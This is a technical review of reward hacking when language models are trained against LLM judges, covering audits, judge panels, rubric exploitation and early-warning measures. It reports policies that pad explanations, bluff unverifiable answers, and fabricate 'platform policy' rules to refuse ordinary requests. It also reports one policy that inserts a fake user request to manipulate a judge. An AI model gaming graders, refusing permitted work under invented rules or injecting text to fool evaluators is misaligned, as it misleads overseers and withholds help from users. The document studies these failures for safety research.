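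*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises choosing the labelled items at random, keeping them separate from any data used to tune the judge, and collecting at least 30 labels for each condition. Thirty is a reasonable minimum for estimating an average score but too few for catching exploitation early. If 5% of accepted answers are hacked, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, but if 1% are hacked, the chance is only 26%.

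When labels are scarce, developers may use the audit subset to improve the judge instead of keeping separate data for that purpose. This can make the judge look more reliable on the subset than it is on the rest of the run. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers adjusted a judge's prompt using 15 labelled directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, agreement was 51.9%.

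### An exact score for every rollout

Checking only a sample leaves some doubt about the rest of the run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by building a task in which a program could score every rollout exactly.

The task used access rules that allowed or blocked a software agent's requests to use tools. Each request had ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's level of authorisation. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered for each one.

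The true score combined precision (the fraction of named features that mattered) and recall (the fraction of deciding features that the explanation named), minus small deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features decided a case and the explanation named only those three, it scored 1. If it also named five irrelevant ones, recall was still 1, but precision fell to 3/8 and the combined score to 0.55.

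The researchers then trained the policy with several imperfect rewards for 150 steps each, while the exact program scored every rollout in the background. One reward checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, and another measured recall without precision. Both ignore irrelevant features, so naming nearly everything scores well. A third reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. The last used a Claude Haiku model as a judge. From a true score of 0.731, the runs ended as follows:

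| Source of reward | Reward reported at the end of training | True score on 96 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program, two runs | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Named features are enough, two runs | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Right decision only | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.865 |

The imperfect rewards all finished at or near the maximum, so the runs that had gone wrong could not be identified from the final rewards, but they could be from the exact scores. With the reward for naming enough features, the policy learned to pad its explanations, and a typical late one named eight features when three decided the case. On the new cases in the first run, this reward was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The recall-only reward was 0.974, against a true score of 0.692.

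In the run that rewarded only the right decision, nearly every rollout stated the right decision, so all rewards within a group were equal and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The true score fell slightly, but the policy had not learned to exploit anything. Developers who see a large gap between reward and exact score should therefore check whether the policy is still learning before concluding that it is exploiting the reward.

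The run with the language-model judge had about the same final score as the two exact runs, which averaged 0.871. It also shows why the starting measurement is useful. At step 0 the judge's score was 0.884 and the true score was 0.731, a gap of about 0.15. By the end, the logged gap was 0.036. Someone who measured the gap only at the beginning might have mistaken the judge's initial overscoring for exploitation.

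That result is reassuring but narrow. It comes from a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, while a program calculated the score. A policy has much less room to persuade the judge in this setup than when the judge grades the whole explanation.

The padding result has more support. In ten further runs with different models and software, the reward for naming enough features always led to a lower true score than training with the exact program, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it.

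Even an exact score can hide a problem if it combines the wrong measures. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding policy on real access rules, it had the highest combined score of any policy, 0.779, because naming almost everything happened to suit those rules. Recording precision and recall separately made the padding visible, since the policy's precision was tied for the lowest.

### Using audits to correct the training

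Developers can also use exact labels to correct what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues proved that the grader's verdicts alone cannot guarantee such a correction, and they tested one based on audits. Each audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct.

The method estimates which parameter change would make accepted errors more common, then moves the policy in the opposite direction. Correct and incorrect responses depend on the same parameters, so this could also make correct ones less likely. A second step therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate keeps rising at the same speed while accepted errors become rarer, correct responses must become more common.

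It is enough to label a sample of the responses. If each accepted response has a one-in-four chance of being audited, counting each error an audit finds as four gives an estimate that is right on average. But the estimates become noisier as audits become rarer, because a few errors then carry a lot of weight.

The researchers tested this on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the checker looked only at the last two digits:

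| Training | Average audits per run | Correct on test prompts | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, every accepted response audited | 292.6 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, one quarter audited | 72.0 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Reducing the audits by three quarters lowered correctness by only 2 percentage points. Auditing half of the accepted responses gave 93.9% correctness, slightly worse than auditing a quarter, but the results varied by several points between the five repetitions. The step that protects the acceptance rate mainly helped early in training. Without it, correctness was lower after five rounds (65.6% compared with 85.0%) but ended just as high.

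The choice of which responses to audit matters more than these figures suggest, because any accepted response could be audited in this experiment. In separate simulations, Moya and colleagues limited audits to a set of responses fixed in advance. When that set included only a small share of the errors, many accepted errors remained at the end. In one simulated task, wider coverage brought them close to zero. The method's guarantee does not cover responses that have no chance of being audited, although correcting audited errors may also reduce similar errors among them.

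The language-model experiment was also very small. Each run produced 320 responses, and even the version with fewer checks covered more than a fifth of them. In a run with 8,192 rollouts per step, the same proportion would mean more than 1,600 checks at every step, which is realistic for a program but not for people.

Once audit results influence training, they are no longer an independent measurement. The policy could learn to avoid errors on the audited prompts and continue to make them elsewhere. Developers who use this correction would need another set of exact answers that never affects training.

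### Exploitation that the audit cannot reach

Developers use a judge mainly because some prompts have no checkable answers, and an audit subset leaves those prompts out. A policy may learn to write correct mathematics but flatter the judge or invent facts when it gives medical advice. The audit would then show a low, steady share of hacked answers throughout the run.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how training can push a policy towards answers that nobody can check. In one of their tasks, a model had to say whether a short Python function was correct or buggy. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program could confirm the failure. Tests cannot prove that a function has no bugs, so training rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it.

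Let $b$ be the payment for answering "correct", $r$ the payment for a confirmed bug, and $p$ the probability that the model's example of a failure works. On a buggy function, "correct" always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the code models gave a working example on about 73.5% of its attempts. With equal rewards, a bluff received 1 and an honest attempt received about 0.735 on average, so training would favour bluffing. Making the reward for a confirmed bug more than about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff would reverse this.

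Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven settings, including logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". The model usually ended up bluffing almost everywhere when the ratio was well below 1, but never did when it was above 1. In three logic-puzzle runs at a ratio of 0.92, the share of honest verdicts dropped to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

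The researchers could measure the bluffing because they had planted the bugs themselves. An audit of only the confirmable answers would have had fewer and fewer to check as the policy stopped claiming to find bugs, and the few remaining claims might all have been valid. In such a task, developers should also record the share of answers that the exact check can cover. A steady fall in that share is a reason to look more closely, even if every checked answer is right.

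Fixed rules, not a language model, assigned these rewards, and the rewards for unchecked answers were deliberate. But the same incentive can arise whenever a judge gives high scores more readily to one kind of answer than to another. The experiments do not show how often a policy would exploit the grader only on unverifiable prompts. Some exploits are likely to spread to other prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them and can respond to any question with an empty phrase such as "Thought process:". An exploit that depends on the subject, such as a false but plausible drug interaction, may never appear in an answer to a mathematics problem.

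Developers can reduce this risk by choosing audit prompts that resemble the rest of the run. In a medical run, these might be questions with an established numerical answer, such as a dose calculated from body weight, written in the same conversational style as the other prompts. A program can also check some parts of an open-ended answer, such as its length or whether it includes a required warning. But a response can pass all of these checks and still give bad advice, and developers usually wanted the judge to decide whether the advice is sound.

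## A panel of three stronger judges: medical and science training with rubrics

When no program can check an answer, developers can regrade it with language models stronger than the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper from the data company Scale AI, tested this on medical and science questions. Three stronger judges that were not used in training graded each answer criterion by criterion, which showed where the training judge gave credit and they did not.

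The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of questions with automatically written rubrics. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met, so an answer credited with 12 of 20 points earned 0.6.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge supplied the reward for one medical run and one science run. At regular checkpoints, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 evaluation prompts, using the same instructions as the training judge.

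Before training, the researchers had measured how well each candidate judge agreed with the panel on ordinary answers:

| Training judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The percentages are shares of all criteria. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. OpenAI made the two training judges and one of the panel members, so the panel is not fully independent of the training judges and would miss errors that the judges share.

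### The exploitation rate

To leave out errors that the training judge already made at the start, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that it has started to credit since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of those new credits that all three panel judges reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,n_k\,j_k}{\sum_k w_k\,n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The indicator $n_k$ is 1 if the training judge marked that criterion as not met at the previous checkpoint but marks it as met now, and $j_k$ is 1 if all three panel judges mark it as not met now. The sums run over every criterion of every evaluation prompt.

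Suppose one prompt asks about frequent headaches and has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before | Training judge, now | Panel judges that accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains three common triggers | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Warns against taking painkillers too often | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
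| Asks about pregnancy before suggesting a medicine | 3 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | not met | not met | 0 of 3 |

The three middle criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. All three panel judges reject only the one about triggers, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The training judge is also wrong about the warning signs, but it already made that mistake at the previous checkpoint. Counting it would have raised the rate to 9 out of 15, or 60%.

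Two of the three panel judges reject the pregnancy criterion, but it is left out of the error count since the panel must be unanimous. Under a majority rule, the rate would be 70%. Because one lenient judge can keep an error out of the count, the reported rate is conservative as long as the three judges are not all too strict in the same way.

The researchers compared the panel's judgments with about 3,200 expert labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "met" and "not met" labels, shown here out of 100. Using unanimous rejection, the panel scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it was about as good as the panel by this measure. The labelled answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges,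 so the comparison did not test the judges on exploits.

### What the panel found

| Run | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, no trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the newly credited weight was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. In the medical setting, two policies trained with it (14 billion and 32 billion parameters) earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

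The exploitation rate is hard to interpret because the judge's random mistakes also create new credits. Suppose a policy does not change between two checkpoints. Its answers meet 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria, and the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time at random. At the second checkpoint, the judge will newly credit about 6.3 unmet criteria (70 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 2.7 met ones (30 × 0.1 × 0.9), which gives an exploitation rate of 70% without any exploitation. If the policy had learned to meet ten more criteria between the checkpoints, the same judge would have produced a rate of about 33%. The rate can therefore rise just because real learning has slowed.

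Random mistakes cannot explain the weak-judge runs completely, though. With purely random errors, the training judge's score would level off when the policy stopped improving. In both runs it was highest at the final checkpoint, while the panel's score peaked around the middle. The scores below are for the policy's answers to the question alone, along with results on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians:

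| Step | Panel score, medical, weak judge | Panel score, science, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, so those scores come from a fourth held-out judge and a different set of rubrics. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost a quarter of its earlier gain, but their scores show a loss of 0.015 out of 0.078, or about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

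These declines are modest compared with those in the mathematics runs, where the policies ended up producing brackets and stock phrases. The medical policy trained with the weak judge was still much better at the end than at the start, and the science policy's panel score barely fell. A developer looking only for a collapse would have missed the problem. Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact turning points could shift with a different random seed.

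*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer decline in a similar experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the same weak judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the model's answers to held-out test questions every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the held-out score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the held-out score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak.

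Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new. Because this measure includes the training judge's initial errors, they treat the two scores moving apart as evidence of exploitation, not the size of the gap between the judges. A constant bias in either judge cannot make the scores move apart, but they acknowledge that a held-out judge whose errors change as the policy changes could.

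### Three kinds of judge error

To find out how the training judge went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the explanations of all four judges for each exploited criterion. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on the structure of the mistake, without mentioning the medical or scientific content, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion.** The criterion asks for three symptoms with an explanation of each. The answer lists three and explains one, and the judge accepts it.
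- **Implicit content treated as explicit.** The criterion asks why a patient should avoid a medicine. The answer only advises against it, and the judge fills in the reason.
- **Imprecise matching.** The criterion asks the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood, and the judge accepts a statement on the same topic.

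The judge already had instructions to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so repeating that rule would probably not be enough. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might remove some of the first kind of error, but the study did not test this. Nobody planted these weaknesses, unlike those in the biased-judge experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

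The classification describes disagreements between the training judge and the panel but does not independently confirm that the panel was right. GPT-5.4 was on the panel, and its task was to explain why the training judge had failed, not to check whether it had.

### The self-internalization gap

Three panel judges grading 300 answers make 900 calls at each checkpoint. The training judge makes far more over a run. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about a million for a similar medical run. But stronger judges cost far more per call. Yang and colleagues report a roughly 20-fold cost difference between their two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also looked for a warning sign that requires no judge.

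Their measure compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric in view. At each checkpoint, the policy receives a question together with its rubric, and an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them. It writes an answer $y_i$. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to this same answer in two settings, once with the rubric in view ($\ell_i^{\text{cond}}$) and once with only the question ($\ell_i^{\text{prompt}}$). With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the self-internalization gap is

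$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{\text{prompt}} - \ell_i^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

The value is normally negative, because an answer written to fit the rubric is less likely when the policy is not given the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.7, so each token is about half as likely on average without the rubric. If training raises the second figure to −0.9, the gap shrinks to −0.4, and each token is about two thirds as likely without the rubric as with it. The policy is now more likely to write such an answer without being given the rubric.

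In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the more useful result is that the gap also turned when the panel's score did. The gap closed until about the middle of training under the weak judge and then began to widen again, while under the strong judge it kept closing until near the end.

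This makes the gap a possible signal for when to stop training. With the weak medical judge, the gap peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, where the researchers also place the peak of the panel's score. Both peaked at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the largest policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Across the three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest. The benefit is small because these policies had not declined very far.

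Answer length is unlikely to explain the pattern. The policies did learn to write longer answers that looked more like a rubric, but answers grew most under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge. If length were closing the gap, the weak-judge runs should have shown the most lasting progress, and they showed the least.

#### How this fits with the need for outside information

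The proof by Moya and colleagues also applies to the self-internalization gap, because the gap depends only on the policy's probabilities and the rubrics, which are the same in the proof's honest and exploited worlds.

It worked in these runs because Qwen2.5-7B writes much better answers when given the rubric, which the proof does not assume. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, well above the best score of any checkpoint without it. The policy already had much of the necessary medical knowledge, and the rubric listed what to include. The gap measures how far the policy has moved towards answers that happen to be good by the panel's standard.

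The outside information therefore comes from what the policy learned before this training and from the panel, which confirmed that the comparison answers were good and stayed good. A developer who uses the gap without a panel has to assume that they were and did. The assumption could fail in a field the policy knows little about, where it might use the rubric's vocabulary but get the substance wrong. It could also fail if training taught the policy to exploit the judge even with the rubric in view. The comparison answers would then get worse, and the gap would close as the ordinary answers approached them.

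Developers also lose an independent check if they train on something close to it. Rezaei and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher and show it the rubric. They train the policy, which doesn't see the rubric, to match the teacher's token probabilities, and no judge grades the training answers. This worked about as well as training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But the method directly trains the policy to behave as if it had the rubric, so a closing gap would mainly confirm that the policy had learned to do so.

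### What the rubric left out

The panel graded with the same rubrics as the training judge, so even if it made no mistakes, it would miss anything important that the rubrics omit. The strong-judge runs looked healthy by every measure so far, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy with the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

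In the comparison without a rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's and better only in completeness. The judge could reward these answers without making any mistakes, because the rubrics mostly gave credit for including things. Criteria requiring facts, disclaimers or stylistic features to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 3.6% depended on whether the answer was correct, and another 5.0% on whether it avoided specified faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers satisfied rose from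 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Longer answers also gave the policy more chances to be wrong. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims did not change. The weak judge seems to have raised that proportion. In a run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Rezaei and colleagues found that the average number of medical claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4 and the false share rose from 30.5% to 45.1%, which means false claims went from about 5 per answer to 17. A language model identified and checked the claims, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

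The judges without a rubric still had instructions in their prompt to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. A developer who values thoroughness more might accept some of the lost conciseness, but would find the drop in accuracy harder to defend.

#### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduced the medical result but blames the way the reward combines criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can earn the points back with many small additions. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics, then used separate criteria agreed by physicians to measure whether its answers were appropriate. They kept the rubric's wording fixed and changed how the judge turned it into a reward. They also tried adding one criterion,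 which asked the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking:

| Training reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the rubric | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with the added criterion | 34.2 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |
| One overall score with the added criterion | 44.1 |

Replacing the sum with one overall score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 lost points, and adding the criterion recovered 8.2. Making both changes recovered 18.1. The experiment therefore supports both explanations but leaves about a third of the loss unexplained. The added criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so its share of the recovery may be somewhat inflated.

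Choosing a held-out judge is also harder without a rubric. In the same study, two judges compared the untrained model with the one trained on the weighted sum. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs they could decide. In science, either judge alone would have given a confident verdict, but the two disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1.2% of such pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The trained model's science answers were more complete and less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the extra material as worth the length.

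In such cases, separate ratings for qualities such as relevance and repetition are more informative than one overall preference, because they show what the policy has gained and lost. They can also give an early warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical training and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. By the first checkpoint, the score on the physicians' criteria had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9.

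## When the held-out judge is fooled too

Re-grading exposed exploitation in the mathematics and medical runs because the held-out judges rejected answers that the training judge accepted. Re-grading fails if the policy learns to write bad answers that both judges accept. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) reports such a case in training on open-ended requests, which have no answer key.

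### Small judges trained by a large one

The held-out judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers treated its scores as the standard of quality, and also used it to train the judges that supplied the reward:

1. The large model scored existing answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce these scores. Some learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score, and then had further training that rewarded scores close to the teacher's.
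3. Each small judge supplied the reward for GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Checkpoint by checkpoint, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts that they had not seen in training.

Liu and colleagues had already built some protection against manipulation into the judges' prompt, because policies in preliminary runs wrote answers crafted to win a high score. They marked where the policy's answer began and ended, and told the judges to treat any answer crafted this way as very poor.

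### A falling score and a rising one

Most policies trained against judges that scored directly eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, but their scores from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, peaked and then fell, which exposed the exploitation. This happened with every size of training judge, although larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. KL penalties of four different strengths, tested with the largest judge, didn't prevent the fall.

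With the reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the training reward also climbed to almost 9, but this time the held-out score rose too, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer comparing the two curves would have concluded that training was going very well.

The outputs showed otherwise. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained Llama policy refused, saying "platform policy" did not allow it to write text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned essays, texts of 350 words and advice about habits.

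The large judge gave this answer a 9. In its reasoning, it accepted the invented rule as real, called the refusal correct and found no adversarial content. The researchers read 100 of this policy's outputs and saw the same strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on new prompts, because the policy could invent a suitable rule for any request.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% against o3-mini on the hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions.

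One reason to suspect the policy's scores was that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a far larger related model, scored only 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on the hard prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models did not reach the same level on the benchmark, so the evidence that this exploit also fools GPT-4.1 comes from a single starting model.

### What the two judges shared

The held-out judge had taught the training judge, so the two were not independent. A weakness in the held-out judge's reasoning could have passed to the training judge. The policy would then have learned to exploit it during training, and the same answers would have fooled the held-out judge.

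To find out what made the reasoning judges different, Liu and colleagues varied how they trained them. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Training judge | Agreement | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores expose exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Yes |
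| 14B, direct score, with rubrics written by the teacher | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained without the teacher's reasoning | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the teacher's reasoning | 86.0 | Yes |
| 8B, trained on short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Yes |
| 8B, trained on medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Less than with short reasoning |
| 4B, trained on long reasoning | 85.9 | No |
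| 8B, trained on long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | No |

The two 4B judges provide the cleanest comparison because they started from the same model, learned from the same teacher's scores and ended with almost the same agreement. Only the judge that had also imitated the teacher's reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Imitating that reasoning therefore had an effect that agreement on ordinary answers didn't reveal. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all, yet the exploits its policies learned did not fool the teacher.

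This fits the idea of an inherited weakness, and there is some precedent for training text passing on a bad habit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from another model's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But those models were policies rather than judges, and the habit was visible in the examples. Nobody has shown that the reasoning in Liu's data contained mistakes about invented policies.

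There is another explanation. Imitating long reasoning may simply have produced a more robust judge that rejected the cruder tricks. The policy would then have earned more reward only by writing better answers or by finding a trick that works on strong judges in general. Two results favour this account:

- The judge trained on short reasoning had also imitated gpt-oss-120b, but its policies' exploits did not carry over to the teacher.
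- Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge also lost ground under gpt-oss-120b, though less severely than those trained with a direct-scoring judge of the same size.

So imitating the teacher did not by itself make exploits transfer. Giving the fake refusals to the reasoning judges that never saw the teacher's reasoning could help separate the explanations. If those judges rejected them, inheritance would be more likely, but the study reports no such test.

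GPT-4.1 was not used to train these judges, and the policy fooled it anyway. The benchmark also used a different judging prompt and different questions, and it compared two answers instead of scoring one. A weakness confined to gpt-oss-120b and its students would not have produced this result. But OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and their training may have had much in common. Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, would have been a better test of independence, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track.

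### A judge from another model family

The usual advice is to choose a held-out judge that is built differently from the training judge, and the most obvious difference is the model family. Zhou tested this on the grade-school mathematics run described earlier, in which a Qwen3 model learned to please itself as judge while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Other models then graded the same answers without a reference. The table shows one of the three runs, and the last column follows from Zhou's error rates and the policy's accuracy:

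| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |

None of the held-out judges would have shown a decline. Gemma, from a different developer, would have shown an improvement of about 12 points in a policy that had learned nothing. But Llama's acceptance rate barely moved while the training judge's rose by 20 points, so the gap between the two nearly doubled, which would have been a warning sign. A judge from a different model family can therefore help, but it is hard to know beforehand which one will.

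Judges from different developers can also make the same mistake of rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward came from judges that saw no reference answer, and the researchers set them to accept only the 35% of answers they were most confident about.

At that setting, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo judges all doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Llama students trained with any of the four refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals they had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the students gave the right capital in 95% of these cases, so they had not forgotten them. A held-out judge with the same doubt would probably not reveal this loss.

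A held-out judge is even less reliable when it is related to the model that wrote the policy's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favour models trained on data from a related source. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the data, 8.9% when another model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the writer came from a different series in the same family. These were fixed evaluations without reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a judge's training history matters more than its brand name.

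A held-out judge can also be too lenient when it is related to the policy. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from every family tested favoured answers from their own family, even though none was grading its own output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake. Such favouritism can't explain why the fake refusals worked, since the policy was a Llama model and none of its judges were.

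### Another prompt

Changing the prompt takes less work than changing the model, but it did not stop the fake refusals. The large judge still missed the pattern after Liu and colleagues altered the format, content and structure of the judging prompt, described the exact trick in it, and added rules to the system prompt, which models should prioritize over other text.

The evidence is better for a prompt that makes the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This approach worked for Zhou's Qwen judge, and it also cut a Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers from about 57% to 3.5%.

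But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In a coding experiment, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with the results of real tests. Committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64.

Having the judge write its own answer first can also fail if it has already read the policy's answer. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is instructed to write its own answer before judging. The policy with the fake refusals did much worse there than on creative writing, where the judge gets no such instruction. The questions and baseline models also differed, so the instruction may not be the reason. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts despite the instruction.

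One of its outputs shows how. A user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then added a fake version of the user's request that demanded two particular headings, the exact code the policy had just written, and the word "done" at the end. GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer to the fake request, copying the policy's code, then marked down o3-mini for ignoring its requirements.

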